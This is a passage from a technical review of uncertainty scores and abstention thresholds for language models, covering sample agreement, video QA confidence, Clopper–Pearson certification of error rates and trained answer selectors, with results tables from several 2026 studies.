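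They also show that the scores disagree about which questions are uncertain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, they took the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each score. Their overlap figures imply that semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score shared about 24% of these questions, and semantic entropy and P(True) about 15%, compared with 10% expected for two random selections. This is a serious practical problem because the choice of score largely determines which questions the system refuses. The low overlap also casts some doubt on their claim that the scores all measure the same thing, although different clustering algorithms can also disagree about the same data.

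Another main objection is that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Researchers therefore check whether high uncertainty goes with wrong answers, but the labels "right" and "wrong" are unreliable for open-ended questions. Changing how similar an answer must be to the reference answer to count as right can change which uncertainty score performs best. The objection matters most for claims that a score measures uncertainty correctly. An abstention rule requires only knowing which answers are wrong, and people can usually judge that for short factual questions.

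On such questions, agreement between samples does predict errors. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and question answering, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The averages were:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 19.7% | 0.655 |
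| Confidence stated by the model | 26.8% | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 9.0% | 0.836 |
| Predicted agreement, from one response | 8.4% | 0.708 |
| Predicted correctness, from one response | 5.1% | 0.732 |

Models give contradictory answers more often when they are wrong, so consistency is evidence of correctness. Agreement among 100 samples ranked errors better than a predictor trained on correctness labels, though the predictor used only one response. Chen and colleagues' description of current methods as "fundamentally blind to factual reality" is therefore too strong. However, consistency can't separate right from wrong among equally consistent answers.

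The row for predicted agreement shows where labels become necessary. Zollo and colleagues sample a few responses to each training question and record only whether the later ones agree with the first. Averaging these results over many similar questions gives the rate at which the model's responses agree. The researchers train a predictor of this rate and then calibrate it with further pairs of responses, so the system needs only one response per question when in use.

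The guarantee for this correction covers agreement rather than accuracy. If a group of answers has an agreement rate of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, the predicted confidence will approach 90% as the number of unlabelled questions grows, which is 15 points too high. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also fail where a model is consistently wrong.

### A threshold with less evidence

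Agreement and stated confidence can both stay high when a model lacks information it needs. Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* by removing frames from videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions and gave its confidence in each answer, first with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with six.

With all the frames, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at a coverage of 63.7%. With only six frames, the median confidence was still 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not indicate when it lacks evidence.

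The averages don't fully support that conclusion. With six frames and the threshold at 0.71, coverage fell to 53.7% and the error rate was 9.3%, so the system abstained more often and its answers were as reliable as before. Without a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3.8 points, and average confidence fell by nearly as much, 3.2 points. Ortiz objects that confidence fell far less than the number of frames, which dropped by two thirds, but many questions need only a few frames. In the paper's main example of overconfidence, the model gave a wrong answer about two dogs. Its confidence was 0.70, so the threshold of 0.71 would have withheld the answer.

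The breakdown by type of question gives better evidence of a problem. There were 100 questions of each type, and the published percentages correspond to these counts at the threshold of 0.71:

| Questions | Answered, all frames | Wrong | Answered, six frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (why or how) | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Temporal (order of events) | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Descriptive (what, who or where) | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |

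On descriptive questions, the system answered as many as before, but its mistakes rose from 6 to 11. The average stayed stable because the system made fewer mistakes on the other two question types. These counts are small, so the increase could partly be chance.

In a separate run, Ortiz also measured confidence by the probability of the chosen letter. Removing half of each video lowered accuracy but barely changed confidence. With only the first half, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% and the average probability from 0.871 to 0.861. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the average probability 0.872. The study covers one older model and one dataset, so it can't show how common this is.

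### Certifying the threshold

A developer can measure how often the system is wrong at a given threshold instead of trusting the score. This requires labelled questions like those the system will receive in use. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The developer then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target error rate.

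The bound is necessary because a small sample can look better than the truth. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 answers and none is wrong. If the true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If a model makes no errors in 100 accepted answers, its true error rate is at most 2.95% with 95% confidence. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is derived directly from the binomial distribution. With two errors in 100, the bound rises to 6.2%. Showing that the error rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 accepted answers without an error, and showing that it is at most 1% requires 299. The simpler Hoeffding bound is much looser, at 12.2% for 100 answers without an error.

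Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being too low and the procedure is more likely to select thresholds that passed by luck. The standard correction divides the allowed chance of failure, δ, by the number of thresholds, K. With 20 thresholds, each bound may fail only 0.25% of the time, and the bound on the error rate for 100 answers without an error rises from 2.95% to 5.8%. The thresholds must also be fixed before anyone looks at the errors.

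Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied this approach to seven open models, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The next table shows results for five of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage, 5% target | Test error | Splits with no threshold | Coverage, 10% target |
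|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 4 | 83.3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 3.9% | 0 | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% |

As with other thresholds chosen on held-out data, the score doesn't have to be calibrated. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is bad, because the procedure measures the errors directly.

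A poor uncertainty score lowers coverage. The 14B Qwen model made fewer errors than Llama, yet at the 5% error target it could answer only 62.1% of questions, compared with Llama's 71.6%. Semantic entropy must have separated Qwen's right and wrong answers less well. If a score were useless, the error rate among accepted answers would be about the same at every threshold. A model with a 12% error rate could then almost never meet a 5% target, and the procedure would normally report that no threshold qualifies. It would do the same if 12% of zero-entropy answers were wrong, so certification at least reveals that semantic entropy is missing errors.

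Dong and Shinnou prove the guarantee with the correction δ/K, but their experiments use plain δ. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a preset order and stops at the first failure. However, their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and keeps the largest that passes. Fixed-sequence testing would also have to start with a threshold that accepts enough answers, because the upper bound on the error rate after a single correct answer is 95%.

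The average test error still stayed below the target in all but two cases. Both exceptions were at the 5% target, where a threshold passed in only a few splits. For the 13B Vicuna model on a set of common-sense questions, a threshold passed in 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those was 5.5%. Thresholds that pass by chance are most likely to show up in such cases, though even a valid procedure may fail with probability δ.

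The guarantee also covers only what the labels measure. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. That threshold may be lenient, since Phillips and colleagues put the typical error rate of their small models at about 30%.

The guarantee also does not hold under distribution shift. Suppose 90% of accepted answers concern familiar topics, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% concern unfamiliar topics, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 3.8%, so with a large enough calibration set, one could certify the threshold for a 5% target. If the accepted answers later come equally from both groups, the error rate rises to 11% at the same threshold.

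### Learning which answers to release

A certified threshold can only be as useful as the score it is applied to, so it is worth training a better score. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to do this with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. One trains the model to say "IDK" when it should abstain. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a selector, a modified copy of the model that reads a question with its proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is right.

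A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer received a penalty of τ, and abstaining scored zero, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct was above τ. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − τ. The selector was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated on 500 more questions. The baseline was the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

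| Test | Score | Coverage | Error rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | calibrated P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

These figures combine results at τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. At 0.65, the selector answered about as many TriviaQA questions as the baseline but lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, the baseline released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9% of them with an 11.3% error rate.

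The gain came from a better ranking, as the selector raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. Using the 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True) had almost no effect, as the experiments with image classifiers would suggest.

Training the model itself gave no clear improvement. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. If every response in a group is an answer, a higher τ lowers all their rewards equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn directly from the size of the penalty only when some responses abstain and others don't. The researchers don't claim that this explains their results, which varied widely between training runs.

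NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions, so it tests the selector under distribution shift. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but its probabilities were too high. At τ = 0.65, the error rate was 45.7% when it should have been at most 35%, and refusing every question would have earned a higher average reward.

Part of this failure may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. In a review of 150 responses from both datasets, 40 that the automatic grading had marked wrong were correct. Correcting the reviewed labels raised the selector's average reward on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is within the margin of error of zero.

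Certifying a threshold for NQ-Open would require labelled questions from that dataset. A 5% error target would require at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. Averaged over the two values of τ, the selector accepted about 48 of the 500 test questions, and 43% of the accepted answers were wrong by the original grading.
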